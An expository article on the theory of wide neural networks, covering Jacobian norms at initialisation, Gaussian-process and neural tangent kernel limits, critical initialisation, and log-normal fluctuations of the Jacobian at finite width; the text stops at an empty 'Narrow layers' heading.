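# Wide neural networks: how Jacobian norms concentrate, and when training follows the neural tangent kernel

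## A network's two Jacobians and what infinite width means

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, its weights and biases. Training starts from random parameters and changes them in small steps, usually by gradient descent, until the outputs fit a set of examples. The outputs depend on the parameters in a complicated, nonlinear way, so in general neither the random starting function nor the course of training has a simple description. Both become much simpler when the network is wide, meaning that each hidden layer (a layer between input and output) has many units.

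Much of the theory of wide networks is about two matrices of derivatives, called Jacobians. One measures how strongly the outputs react to a change in the input, and the other how strongly they react to a change in the weights. At random weights a Jacobian is a random matrix, but in a wide network of moderate depth its overall size can be almost the same from one draw of the weights to the next. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) connected this regularity to training by showing that a function of two inputs, built from the derivatives with respect to the weights, governs how gradient descent changes the outputs.

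### The network and its random weights

In a fully connected network every unit takes in the values of all units in the layer before it. The network here has n₀ inputs, L hidden layers of n units each, and k outputs; n is its width and L its depth. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, φ(h) = max(h, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Writing hˡ for the vector of sums in layer l before the activation function acts (the preactivations), the network is

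h¹ = (σ/√n₀) W¹x + βb¹

hˡ⁺¹ = (σ/√n) Wˡ⁺¹φ(hˡ) + βbˡ⁺¹, for l = 1, …, L

f(x) = hᴸ⁺¹

At initialisation, every entry of the weight matrices W and bias vectors b is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The constant σ sets the scale of the weights, and β sets the scale of the biases. Dividing by √n keeps the sums at a stable size as n grows, because a sum of n independent terms with mean 0 and variance of order 1 typically has size of order √n.

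This way of writing the network is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) parameterisation. The standard parameterisation, which is closer to what practitioners use, has no prefactors. It gives the weights a variance of σ²/n, or σ²/n₀ in the first layer, and the biases a variance of β². The two parameterisations produce the same distribution of functions at initialisation, but the derivatives that gradient descent uses differ. Under the NTK parameterisation, the derivative with respect to a trainable weight is σ/√n times as large as under the standard one.

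Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, note that a network of fixed size trains identically under the standard and NTK parameterisations if one rescales the learning rate of each weight matrix and bias vector by the right factor. Jacot and colleagues used a learning rate of 1.0 with β = 0.1, and compared the behaviour to that of an ordinary network of width 100 with a learning rate of 0.01. Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues (2020), in *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization*, point out that as n goes to infinity, the neural tangent kernel diverges under the standard parameterisation, while the largest stable learning rate shrinks like 1/n. The NTK parameterisation avoids this, but in its limit the relative widths of the layers no longer affect training, although they do in finite networks.

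### The input-output Jacobian and the parameter Jacobian

The input-output Jacobian J(x) is the k by n₀ matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. It measures how sensitive the outputs are to the input when the weights are fixed. The parameter Jacobian G(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to all weights and biases, evaluated at a fixed input x. A network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 units and 10 outputs has 2,797,010 parameters, so G(x) has almost 28 million entries, while J(x) has 7,840. Widening the hidden layers adds columns to G but doesn't change the shape of J.

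This example uses a network small enough to differentiate by hand, with two inputs, one hidden layer of two ReLU units, one output and no biases. With σ² = 2, the prefactors σ/√n₀ and σ/√n both equal 1, so the arithmetic stays in whole numbers. The weights into the two hidden units are w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (−1, 1), and the output weights are a = (1, −2). At the input x = (1, 2), both hidden units are active, so φ′ = 1 for each.

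| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Preactivations | h₁ = w₁·x, h₂ = w₂·x | 3, 1 |
| Output | f = a₁φ(h₁) + a₂φ(h₂) | 1 |
| Input-output Jacobian J | a₁φ′(h₁)w₁ + a₂φ′(h₂)w₂ | (3, −1) |
| Derivative in w₁ | a₁φ′(h₁)x | (1, 2) |
| Derivative in w₂ | a₂φ′(h₂)x | (−2, −4) |
| Derivative in a | (φ(h₁), φ(h₂)) | (3, 1) |

Placing the last three rows side by side gives the parameter Jacobian, G = (1, 2, −2, −4, 3, 1). Both Jacobians contain the output weights and the slopes φ′, but J multiplies them by the first-layer weights, whereas G multiplies them by the input and also contains the hidden activations.

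The size of such a matrix can be measured by either of two norms. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is √10 for J and √35 for G. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. The two norms are equal for a matrix with a single row, but they can differ when the network has a second output. If that output has weights (1, 1), J gains a second row (0, 2), its Frobenius norm becomes √14, about 3.74, and its spectral norm becomes about 3.26. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, and the Frobenius norm is at most √k times the spectral norm.

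The Frobenius norm of J measures the output's average sensitivity to small input changes, and the spectral norm measures its worst-case sensitivity. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) show that adding small independent Gaussian noise with variance ε to each input coordinate produces an expected squared output change of ε times the squared Frobenius norm. They measured this norm for the class probabilities of thousands of trained image classifiers and found that networks with a smaller norm near the data tended to do better on new images. The spectral norm determines how much an adversary can change the output by choosing the most damaging small disturbance.

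The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the parameter gradients at two inputs,

Θ(x, x′) = G(x) G(x′)ᵀ,

a k by k matrix, or a single number when there is one output. If both inputs are the same, each diagonal entry is the squared length of one row of G(x). The trace of Θ(x, x) is therefore exactly the squared Frobenius norm of the parameter Jacobian. In the example with one output Θ(x, x) = 35; the second output contributes a diagonal entry of 20, and the trace becomes 55. For a different input, say x′ = (1, 0), only the first hidden unit is active, G(x′) = (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) for the first output, and Θ(x, x′) = 1 + 3 = 4.

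### Why a norm can be random and yet predictable

A random quantity concentrates when its spread becomes small relative to its expectation. The simplest cause is averaging, as in the law of large numbers. If n independent random numbers have the same nonzero mean μ and the same standard deviation s, their average also has mean μ. Because variances of independent terms add, the average has standard deviation s/√n, and its relative spread is s/(|μ|√n). Averaging 100 times as many terms therefore reduces the relative spread by a factor of 10.

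The squared norm of G has this form in a network with one hidden layer. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, writes the kernel of such a network as an average over the hidden units, in which every unit contributes an independent copy of the same random quantity. For one output, no biases, ReLU units and σ² = 2, the contribution of unit j to Θ(x, x) is

2φ(hⱼ)² + (4|x|²/n₀) aⱼ²φ′(hⱼ)²,

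where |x| is the length of the input. Its mean is 4|x|²/n₀, and a short Gaussian calculation gives the average over n units a relative spread of √(3/n). With two hidden units that is 122 percent: the value 35 in the worked example comes from a distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation about 12. With 300 units the relative spread is 10 percent, and with 30,000 it is 1 percent. Deeper networks need more care, because the units of a later layer all depend on the same random layer below them and their contributions are no longer independent.

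### What the outputs do at infinite width

The outputs do not concentrate. In the one-hidden-layer network, f(x) is (σ/√n) times the sum of the terms aⱼφ(hⱼ), which have mean zero because the output weights are as often negative as positive. Because the sum is scaled by 1/√n rather than 1/n, its spread neither vanishes nor grows as n increases. The output therefore stays random, and by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian. Radford Neal proved this for networks with one hidden layer in the 1990s. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) explains that the preactivations are Gaussian at every width because they are linear in Gaussian weights, that the activation function makes them non-Gaussian, and that summing over many units makes the result approximately Gaussian again. *Lecture notes* (2026), on Gaussian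 processes and feature learning, extends the argument to deep networks by induction on the layers.

The limit is a Gaussian process, that is, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. With mean zero, it is fixed completely by its covariance, the NNGP kernel (for neural network Gaussian process). Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, set out the layer recursion for this kernel. In the notation above it begins with

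K¹(x, x′) = β² + σ² x·x′/n₀

and continues with

Kˡ⁺¹(x, x′) = β² + σ² E[φ(u)φ(v)].

Here u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances Kˡ(x, x) and Kˡ(x′, x′), and covariance Kˡ(x, x′). Each output has covariance Kᴸ⁺¹, and different outputs become independent. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, quotes a version of the theorem in which the weights need not be Gaussian, only independent with all moments finite.

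For ReLU units with σ² = 2 and no biases, the recursion keeps the variance at 2|x|²/n₀ in every layer. The ReLU zeroes the negative half of a symmetric distribution, so E[φ(u)²] is half the variance of u, and multiplying by σ² = 2 restores the original variance. However, different inputs become more correlated as they pass through a deep random ReLU network. Two perpendicular inputs of equal length start with correlation 0, which rises to 1/π, about 0.32, after one hidden layer and about 0.49 after two.

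*Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (Nica and Ortmann, 2026) gives perhaps the clearest explanation of why the outputs of a wide network are nearly Gaussian. If the weights are Gaussian and the values in layer l are held fixed, the next layer's preactivations are exactly Gaussian at any width. Their covariance is, up to the constants σ² and β², the average of φ(hⱼ(x))φ(hⱼ(x′)) over the n units of layer l. Every departure from a Gaussian comes from the randomness of that average, which fluctuates by order 1/√n, so the Gaussian limit of the outputs follows from the concentration of the average. Because the fluctuations have mean zero, their first-order effect cancels, and at fixed depth the probability of any event involving finitely many units differs from its Gaussian value by at most order 1/n. For general weights, Celli obtains a rate of 1/√n.

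### Fixed depth, growing width

In these results, "infinite width" means that n goes to infinity while the depth, the numbers of inputs and outputs, and the set of data points stay fixed. *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks* (2022) remarks that most work on infinitely wide networks makes this assumption. The assumption matters because the errors of order 1/n add up over the layers.

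Nica and Ortmann have an exact formula for ReLU networks with σ² = 2, no biases and a single input. Scale an output to variance 1. Its fourth cumulant, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a Gaussian, is

3[(1 + 5/n)ᴸ − 1].

With n = 100, the fourth cumulant is 0.31 for two hidden layers and 1.43 for eight. If L stays fixed and n grows, it goes to zero like 15L/n. If L grows in proportion to n, it does not go to zero, because it depends on the ratio L/n. For example, a network of width 100 with 10 hidden layers and a network of width 10,000 with 1,000 hidden layers both have a fourth cumulant of about 1.9.

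From one layer to the next, the squared size of the signal is multiplied by a random factor close to 1, whose variance is of order 1/n. Over L layers, the logarithm of the product of these factors has a variance of order L/n. If L/n is held constant as width and depth grow, the variance of a unit therefore remains random, with a log-normal distribution, whereas the recursion for K predicts a fixed number. The neural tangent kernel behaves in the same way. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) cites a proof that the kernel of a fully connected network stays random when width and depth go to infinity together, but is deterministic when width goes to infinity first.

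Depth can still grow if it grows slowly enough. Celli proves convergence to the Gaussian limit for general Lipschitz activation functions, those with bounded slope, as long as L is at most of order (log₂ n)^(1/3). This expression is only 2.7 for a million units, but Celli says the condition is not sharp in several cases. For ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and a single input, for example, suitable variances give an error bound of order L/n. In residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, the order in which width and depth go to infinity need not matter. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (2023) proves this for the covariance when the corrections are scaled by 1/√L.

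### How a gradient step changes the outputs

Everything so far concerns a network before training. Let θ be the vector of all weights and biases, η the learning rate, and eᵢ the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs at training example xᵢ. For the squared error ½|f(xᵢ) − yᵢ|² this is simply f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, the current error. In continuous time, gradient descent and the chain rule give

dθ/dt = −η Σᵢ G(xᵢ)ᵀeᵢ

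df(x)/dt = G(x) dθ/dt

df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) eᵢ

The last line is gradient descent in function space. It contains only the errors on the training examples and the kernel, which determines how far the error at xᵢ moves the output at x, and no individual weights. The derivation does not use width, so at each moment it is exact for any network whose outputs are differentiable in the weights.

We can check this on the two-unit network. Suppose the target at x = (1, 2) is 2, so the error is −1, and we take one discrete step with η = 0.01. The kernel predicts that f(x) rises by 0.01 × 35 = 0.35, and that the output at x′ = (1, 0), which is not a training example, rises by 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. Recomputing the network with the new weights gives rises of 0.3505 and 0.0403. The small differences come from the second-order effects of taking a finite step.

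If Θ were a known, fixed matrix, the last equation would be linear in the outputs for squared error, and we could solve it without training a network. In a finite network, Θ depends on the random initial weights and changes during training. The first draw of weights gave Θ(x, x) = 35, but another draw, w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and a = (1, 1), gives 15. The single training step above moved the kernel from 35 to about 35.2, because it changed the weights and G depends on them.

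A network's kernel can have either of two properties without the other. The first is concentration at initialisation, which means that the kernel is nearly the same in every random draw of the weights. The second is that the kernel stays the same during training, which depends on how far the weights move and how quickly the parameter Jacobian changes along the way.

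## How the expected Jacobian norm changes from layer to layer

The size of the input-output Jacobian depends much more on depth than on width. The Jacobian is a product with one factor per layer, so it grows or shrinks exponentially with depth unless the weights have the right variance. The expected norm takes a few lines to calculate, and for ReLU networks the result is exact at every width.

### A product of weights and slopes

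A small change in the input passes through the layers one at a time. Each weight matrix multiplies the change, and each hidden unit then multiplies its own entry by φ′(hⱼ), the slope of the activation function at that unit's preactivation. If Dˡ is the diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of layer l, the chain rule gives

J = (σ/√n)Wᴸ⁺¹Dᴸ · (σ/√n)WᴸDᴸ⁻¹ ⋯ (σ/√n)W²D¹ · (σ/√n₀)W¹.

ReLU slopes are 0 or 1, so each D removes the inactive units and leaves the others unchanged. In the two-unit example, both units were active and both prefactors were 1, so the product is the row (1, −2) times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which is (3, −1), as before.

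Backpropagation, which computes the gradients for training, multiplies by the same matrices in the opposite order. The gradient that reaches an early layer therefore grows or shrinks with the hidden-to-hidden Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one hidden layer's preactivations with respect to those of an earlier layer. If this Jacobian vanishes, the early layers barely learn, and if it explodes, training becomes unstable.

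### The factor χ

Let gⱼˡ be the gradient of preactivation hⱼˡ with respect to the input. It is one row of the Jacobian up to layer l. A unit in the next layer has the gradient

gᵢˡ⁺¹ = (σ/√n) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ′(hⱼˡ) gⱼˡ.

Its squared length contains a product WᵢⱼWᵢₘ for every pair of units j and m. The weights of the new layer are independent of everything below them, so this product has mean 0 when j and m differ and mean 1 when they are the same. Only the diagonal terms survive:

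E|gᵢˡ⁺¹|² = (σ²/n) Σⱼ E[φ′(hⱼˡ)² |gⱼˡ|²].

So far there is no approximation. If a unit's squared slope is uncorrelated with the squared length of its gradient, the expectation on the right splits into two, and

E|gˡ⁺¹|² = χₗ E|gˡ|², with χₗ = σ² E[φ′(hˡ)²].

In the first layer the gradient is a row of W¹ times σ/√n₀, and its expected squared length is σ². The expected squared Frobenius norm per output unit is therefore

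E‖J‖² / k = σ² χ₁χ₂ ⋯ χ_L.

Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, prove this recursion in the limit of infinite width. (The formula for χ in their main text has a second factor σ², which is a misprint; their proof has only one.)

For ReLU units, the splitting step holds without taking a limit. Reversing the sign of all the weights and the bias that feed unit j reverses hⱼ and gⱼ. The reversed values are as likely as the original draw, and they leave |gⱼ|² unchanged but switch the slope between 0 and 1, so exactly half of the squared length passes through on average. For other activation functions, the slope and the gradient are somewhat correlated. In a wide network, this correlation involves only one of the n₀ input directions, that of x, so the error is of relative order 1/n₀. The error disappears for Jacobians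 between two wide hidden layers.

Each layer also multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by about χ. Physicists call the regime with χ < 1 ordered and the regime with χ > 1 chaotic. An initialisation is critical if the expected norm neither grows nor shrinks exponentially with depth, which requires χₗ to approach 1.

### ReLU networks

With half of the slopes equal to 1 and half equal to 0, χ = σ²/2 in every layer. The critical value is σ² = 2, which in the standard parameterisation means a weight variance of 2/n. Practitioners know this choice as He initialisation. Small deviations from it matter in a deep network, as the values for 50 hidden layers show:

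| σ² | χ | χ⁵⁰ | Expected squared norm per output | Its square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.0052 | 0.0093 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 117 | 258 | 16.1 |

Raising or lowering the variance by 10 percent changes the squared norm by a factor of more than 100. Doshi and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a correlation length, ξ = 1/|log χ|, the number of layers over which the squared norm changes by a factor of e. The correlation length is 9.5 layers for σ² = 1.8 and 10.5 for σ² = 2.2, and gradients remain usable over a small multiple of that length.

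A single small network's squared Jacobian norm can be far from its expected value. In the two-unit example, σ² = 2 and the expected squared norm is 2, but the draw in the table had a squared norm of 10.

The ReLU formula contains neither the input nor the hidden width, but this isn't true of every piecewise linear network. Tseran and Montúfar (2023), in *Expected Gradients of Maxout Networks and Consequences to Parameter Initialization*, studied maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions of their input. The maximum tends to select weights that point along the input, so a maxout unit stretches changes in that direction more than others, and flipping signs doesn't even this out as it does for ReLU. They estimated the expected squared stretch from 10,000 random networks of width 2 at each point of a grid of inputs, and found that it varied with the input for maxout but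 not for ReLU.

### Smooth activation functions

The slope of a smooth function such as tanh depends on how large the preactivation is, so χₗ depends on the variance Kˡ (short for Kˡ(x, x), from the NNGP recursion). We therefore have to follow both χₗ and Kˡ through the layers.

Take an odd function that bends towards the horizontal, φ(z) ≈ z − cz³ near zero, with σ² = 1 and no biases. Using E[z⁴] = 3K² for a Gaussian of variance K, and keeping only the leading corrections,

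Kˡ⁺¹ ≈ Kˡ − 6c(Kˡ)²

χₗ ≈ 1 − 6cKˡ.

By the first line, 1/K increases by about 6c per layer, so Kˡ ≈ 1/(6cl) at large depth. Substituting this into the second line gives χₗ ≈ 1 − 1/l, which doesn't depend on c. The product of these factors falls in proportion to 1/l, so the expected squared norm halves between layer 50 and layer 100. In a ReLU network with σ² = 1.8, it falls by 99.5 percent over the same 50 layers.

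The same calculation applies to tanh, the sine function and, after rescaling, the error function erf. The slope of erf at zero is 2/√π, so its critical σ² is π/4 instead of 1. Doshi and colleagues tested the prediction on erf networks of width 1,000 with 250 layers, averaging over 100 random draws, and found the 1/l decay. In ReLU networks of the same width and 100 layers, the norm stayed level.

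This slow decay occurs only at the critical point without biases. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) shows that a critical point at zero variance exists whenever the activation function is zero at the origin and has a nonzero slope there. Whether the variance shrinks towards zero, as it does for tanh and erf, depends on the function. With biases, erf has a line of critical settings. At σ² = 2.36 and β² = 0.61, for example, the variance converges exponentially fast to 2, where χ = 1. As a result, χ differs from 1 only in the first layers, and the norm levels off at a constant.

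In *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, Lesser and Chowdhury (2026) contrast tanh with Swish and GELU, two smooth relatives of ReLU for which a small variance grows with depth until it reaches a finite value. They then assign each unit either tanh or Swish at random. In a wide layer the two contributions average, and at one mixing fraction the shrinking from tanh cancels the growth from Swish, so the variance does not depend on depth. The networks they trained on two standard image datasets did best near that fraction. The mixture is useful for methods that need second derivatives, which ReLU does not supply.

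### Measuring χ in a given network

The integrals that give χ may have no closed form for a complicated architecture, so Doshi and colleagues measure χ instead. They define the averaged partial Jacobian norm as the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from layer l₀ to layer l, divided by the number of units in layer l and averaged over random initialisations. This norm obeys the recursion above, and for two neighbouring layers deep in the network it equals χ.

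Computing the full Jacobian J between two layers of width 500 would take 500 backward passes, one per unit, but a single pass with a random vector is enough to estimate its squared Frobenius norm. If v has independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, one backward pass computes Jᵀv. The expected squared length of Jᵀv is the squared Frobenius norm of J, because the cross terms again have mean zero. For example, if J has two outputs and rows (3, −1) and (0, 2), the squared length is 10 for v = (1, 1) and 18 for v = (1, −1). Their average is 14, the exact squared norm.

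The authors used this estimator to map χ over a range of σ and β for fully connected networks with L = 50 and n = 500, with 100 random draws for each setting. The measured boundary between the ordered and chaotic regimes was close to the line they had calculated for infinite width. They also trained networks of this size for ten epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Plain networks trained well only near the critical line. However, a network that is easy to train can still perform poorly on new data, so criticality is only weak evidence of the trained model's quality.

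### Residual connections and LayerNorm

Modern networks rarely depend on such fine tuning because two common components change the recursion. A residual connection of strength μ adds μ times the previous layer's preactivations to the new ones. LayerNorm subtracts the layer's mean from each preactivation and divides by the layer's standard deviation, so in a wide network the activation function receives a standard Gaussian z whatever the variance K is.

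A residual connection alone makes matters worse for ReLU. Its derivative adds μ² to χ, and with μ = 1 and σ² = 2 the squared norm doubles in every layer, which amounts to a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 50 layers. If LayerNorm acts on the preactivations before the activation function, the recursion becomes

Kˡ⁺¹ = σ²E[φ(z)²] + β² + μ²Kˡ

χₗ = σ²E[φ′(z)²] / Kˡ + μ².

For μ = 1, every layer adds the same amount to K, so K grows linearly with depth. The first term of χₗ therefore falls like 1/l, and χₗ ≈ 1 + a/l with

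a = σ²E[φ′(z)²] / (σ²E[φ(z)²] + β²).

For every σ and β, the squared norm grows as a power law, lᵃ, rather than exponentially. Doshi and colleagues call the architecture critical for any initialisation in this sense. For ReLU without biases, a = 1. With σ² = 2 and an input of squared length n₀, the recursion gives growth by a factor of exactly 26 over 50 layers, compared with 10¹⁵ without LayerNorm.

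| Network | χₗ at large depth | Expected squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, σ² = 2, no biases | 1 | constant |
| tanh or erf at the critical point without biases | 1 − 1/l | falls like 1/l |
| ReLU with residual connections, μ = 1 | 1 + σ²/2 | grows exponentially |
| erf with residual connections, μ = 1 | 1 + c/√l | grows like exp(2c√l) |
| LayerNorm and residual connections, μ = 1 | 1 + a/l | grows like lᵃ |

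For the erf network in the fourth row, where c is a new constant that depends on σ and β, the norm grows faster than any power of depth but more slowly than an exponential. Doshi and colleagues call this network subcritical. They also tested their method on practical image models, including an MLP-Mixer, which is built from fully connected layers with LayerNorm. At 100 blocks, it trained well from various initialisations with μ = 1, but only near the critical line with μ = 0.5.

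The difference between the last two rows matters for transformers because some recent designs replace LayerNorm with a simple function such as tanh(αh) or erf(αh), applied to each unit separately. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) extends the recursion to attention layers, in which the positions of a sequence exchange information. It assumes that attention is uniform at initialisation and that all positions are statistically alike. The expected Jacobian norm then follows a power law in transformers with LayerNorm at the start of each block, and has the faster, subcritical growth in transformers that use the replacements. Measurements in a vision transformer with 128 blocks agreed with the theory in the middle and deep layers, typically to within a factor of 1.25. In training, the erf version was more sensitive than the LayerNorm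 version to depth and to the initial weights, especially when α was large.

### The spectral norm grows even at criticality

A constant Frobenius norm leaves open how the stretching is distributed over directions. A matrix has singular values, the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of their squares, and the spectral norm is the largest of them. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the whole distribution for a hidden-to-hidden Jacobian that spans L layers of infinite width. The mean squared singular value is χᴸ, in agreement with the recursion. For ReLU networks with Gaussian weights, the largest squared singular value is approximately

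2eL · χᴸ

at large L. At the critical point χ = 1, this grows in proportion to depth. Over 50 layers it reaches about 270, which makes the spectral norm about 16, although the root mean square of the singular values is still 1.

Singular values are already uneven in a single layer without an activation function. If its weights form a large n × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/n, the mean squared singular value is 1 and the largest is 4. In a product of L such matrices, the largest squared singular value grows like eL rather than 4ᴸ, because the matrices are independent and their strongest directions don't line up. The mean stays at 1, so most of the others shrink towards zero. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) describes the resulting Jacobian as dominated by a few directions. The number of directions that account for the norm (the effective rank) also affects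 how much the norm varies between random draws.

The expected squared spectral norm grows linearly with depth for Jacobians between wide hidden layers, but this growth requires many output directions. For a network with k outputs, the squared spectral norm cannot exceed the squared Frobenius norm, whose expectation in a critical ReLU network is 2k at any depth. The expected squared spectral norm of the input-output Jacobian of such a network with ten outputs, such as a classifier, therefore cannot grow linearly with depth.

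Using random orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths, instead of Gaussian ones helps some networks. *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2018) gives the variance of the squared singular values at criticality. For ReLU, it is 2L with Gaussian weights and still L with orthogonal ones, because the ReLU removes half of the directions in each layer. For erf with orthogonal weights, a small enough preactivation variance makes the variance of the squared singular values arbitrarily small at any fixed depth. All singular values are then close to 1, which is called dynamical isometry. In the 2017 paper's experiments, 200-layer networks closer to this condition learned faster, so trainability does not depend on the expected Frobenius norm alone.

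### Sparse and correlated weights

The results above assume independent weights from one distribution. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, and training both break this assumption. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues, 2025) examines how far the spectral norm result still holds in ReLU networks without biases. For Gaussian weights, its theorem gives a norm of order L(σ²/2)ᴸ. This must be the squared norm, because multiplying every weight by a positive constant t leaves the ReLU slopes unchanged and multiplies the Jacobian over L layers by tᴸ, but multiplies the formula by t²ᴸ. The spectral norm itself therefore grows like √L at σ² = 2.

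Their main theorem, in its 2026 revision, is a universality result. If the depth stays fixed while the width goes to infinity, the spectral norm has the same limit as with independent Gaussian weights, provided that the entries have variance 2/n, no single entry is too large, and dependence between entries is weak enough.

For random pruning, the rule is to divide the surviving weights by √(1 − s), where s is the fraction removed. Without this correction, removing half the weights halves χ, and over 50 layers the norm falls by a factor of about 3 × 10⁷. The theorem still holds if s approaches 1 as the network widens, as long as the surviving fraction stays well above (log n)⁹/n.

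Pruning the smallest weights requires a different correction from random pruning, because the large weights that remain carry much of the variance. The largest 10 percent of Gaussian weights hold 44 percent of the original variance, so the right rescaling factor is about 1.5. Using the random-pruning factor of 3.2 would make χ about 4.4. In the paper's experiments on Fashion-MNIST with randomly pruned networks of width 256, rescaling made deep networks considerably easier to train.

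For dependent weights, the condition is that the correlation between any two entries of the same weight matrix is

o(n^(−3/2) / log n),

meaning that it shrinks faster than this expression as n grows. At n = 256 the expression is about 0.00004. In simulations at that width, adding a shared random term that produced correlations of up to 0.00006 left the norm close to that of independent weights, particularly up to a depth of 40.

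This result isn't proven for trained networks, because it requires Gaussian entries and independent layers, and training guarantees neither. The analysis also treats the ReLU slopes as coin flips independent of the weights. The authors found no clear violation of this assumption in networks with independent or weakly correlated weights, but with strong correlations the slopes became visibly dependent on one another.

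## How closely one random network's Jacobian norm follows the expectation

The recursion for the expected norm gives an average over many random networks, but training starts from a single one. In the two-unit example, the expected squared norm was 2, while the sampled network's was 10. Wider layers reduce this variation between networks, but some remains, and how much depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs.

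### One direction in a linear network

Take a unit vector u in the input space. The squared length |Ju|² measures how strongly the network stretches a small input change in that direction. This squared stretch is easiest to follow without an activation function and with σ² = 1, when each hidden layer multiplies a vector v by W/√n. The entries of Wv are independent Gaussians with variance |v|², so the layer multiplies the squared length of v by

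(z₁² + … + zₙ²)/n,

where the z's are independent standard Gaussians. Statisticians call the sum a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom. It has mean n and variance 2n, so the factor has mean 1 and variance 2/n.

The distribution of this factor doesn't depend on the direction of v, so the factors of different layers are independent. Over L layers, the squared stretch is therefore exactly a product of L independent chi-squared variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom. For ten layers of width 1,000, each factor typically differs from 1 by 4.5 percent, and the product by about 14 percent.

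*Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) uses this example to show that the order of the limits matters. The product converges to 1 as the width goes to infinity at fixed depth, but it tends to zero in almost every draw as the depth goes to infinity at fixed width, even though its mean remains 1.

### One direction in a ReLU network

Hanin and Nica prove that the layers of a ReLU network contribute independent factors, even though the slopes depend on the same weights that do the stretching. They apply the sign reversal from the calculation of χ to randomly chosen units throughout the network. This shows that replacing all the slopes with fair coin flips, independent of each other and of the weights, leaves the distribution of the Jacobian's singular values unchanged. The result is exact at every width and allows biases.

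At the critical value σ² = 2, a hidden layer multiplies the squared length by the average of 2ξⱼzⱼ² over its n units, where the coin flip ξⱼ is 0 or 1. Each term has mean 1. Since E[z⁴] = 3, its second moment is 4 · ½ · 3 = 6, so its variance is 5. The layer's factor therefore has variance 5/n, compared with 2/n in the linear network.

The logarithm of the squared stretch is a sum of many small independent terms, which suggests a Gaussian. Let Z be the squared stretch from the input to the last hidden layer, divided by its expected value. The theorem of Hanin and Nica is that log Z is approximately Gaussian with

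mean −β/2 and variance β, where β = 5(1/n₁ + … + 1/n_L).

The hidden layers have widths n₁, …, n_L, so β = 5L/n if every width equals n. The mean of the logarithm is negative because Z has mean 1, and a log-normal variable with log-variance β has mean 1 only if its logarithm has mean −β/2.

| Hidden layers | β | Spread of log Z | Median of Z | Middle two-thirds of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of width 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.78 to 1.22 |
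| 50 of width 500 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.38 to 1.58 |

The median lies below the mean because a few networks with a very large stretch pull the mean up. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) illustrates this with a quantity that each layer multiplies by 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. Its mean stays at 1, but in most draws it shrinks by about 1 percent every two layers. A network with as many layers as units per layer has β = 5, and its median squared stretch is 8 percent of the expected value. Keeping the typical stretch constant in a ReLU network would require raising σ² from 2 to 2e^(5/(2n)), which is 2.08 at width n = 64.

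Hanin and Nica also bound the error of the Gaussian approximation to log Z. The largest error in the cumulative probabilities is at most a constant times (Σ 1/nₗ²)^(1/5). This bound goes to zero even when depth grows in proportion to width, but slowly. For 50 layers of width 500, it is still 0.18 times the unknown constant. Their estimates of the moments are much sharper. For the same network, the log-normal law gives a second moment of e^0.5 = 1.649, and the exact value for Gaussian weights is (1 + 5/n)ᴸ = 1.645.

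The same power of 1 + 5/n appeared earlier in the fourth cumulant of the outputs. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(x) = J(x)x, so its output is the Jacobian applied to one particular direction, that of the input.

The shape of the weight distribution matters little. For non-Gaussian weights, β has an additional term 2(μ₄ − 3)Σuᵢ⁴/n₁, where μ₄ is the fourth moment of a weight scaled to variance 1. Only the first layer contributes to this term, because later layers receive vectors already spread over many units. For uniformly distributed weights and a direction along one input coordinate, the term is −2.4/n₁, which changes β from 0.05 to 0.048 in the ten-layer example.

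### Narrow layers

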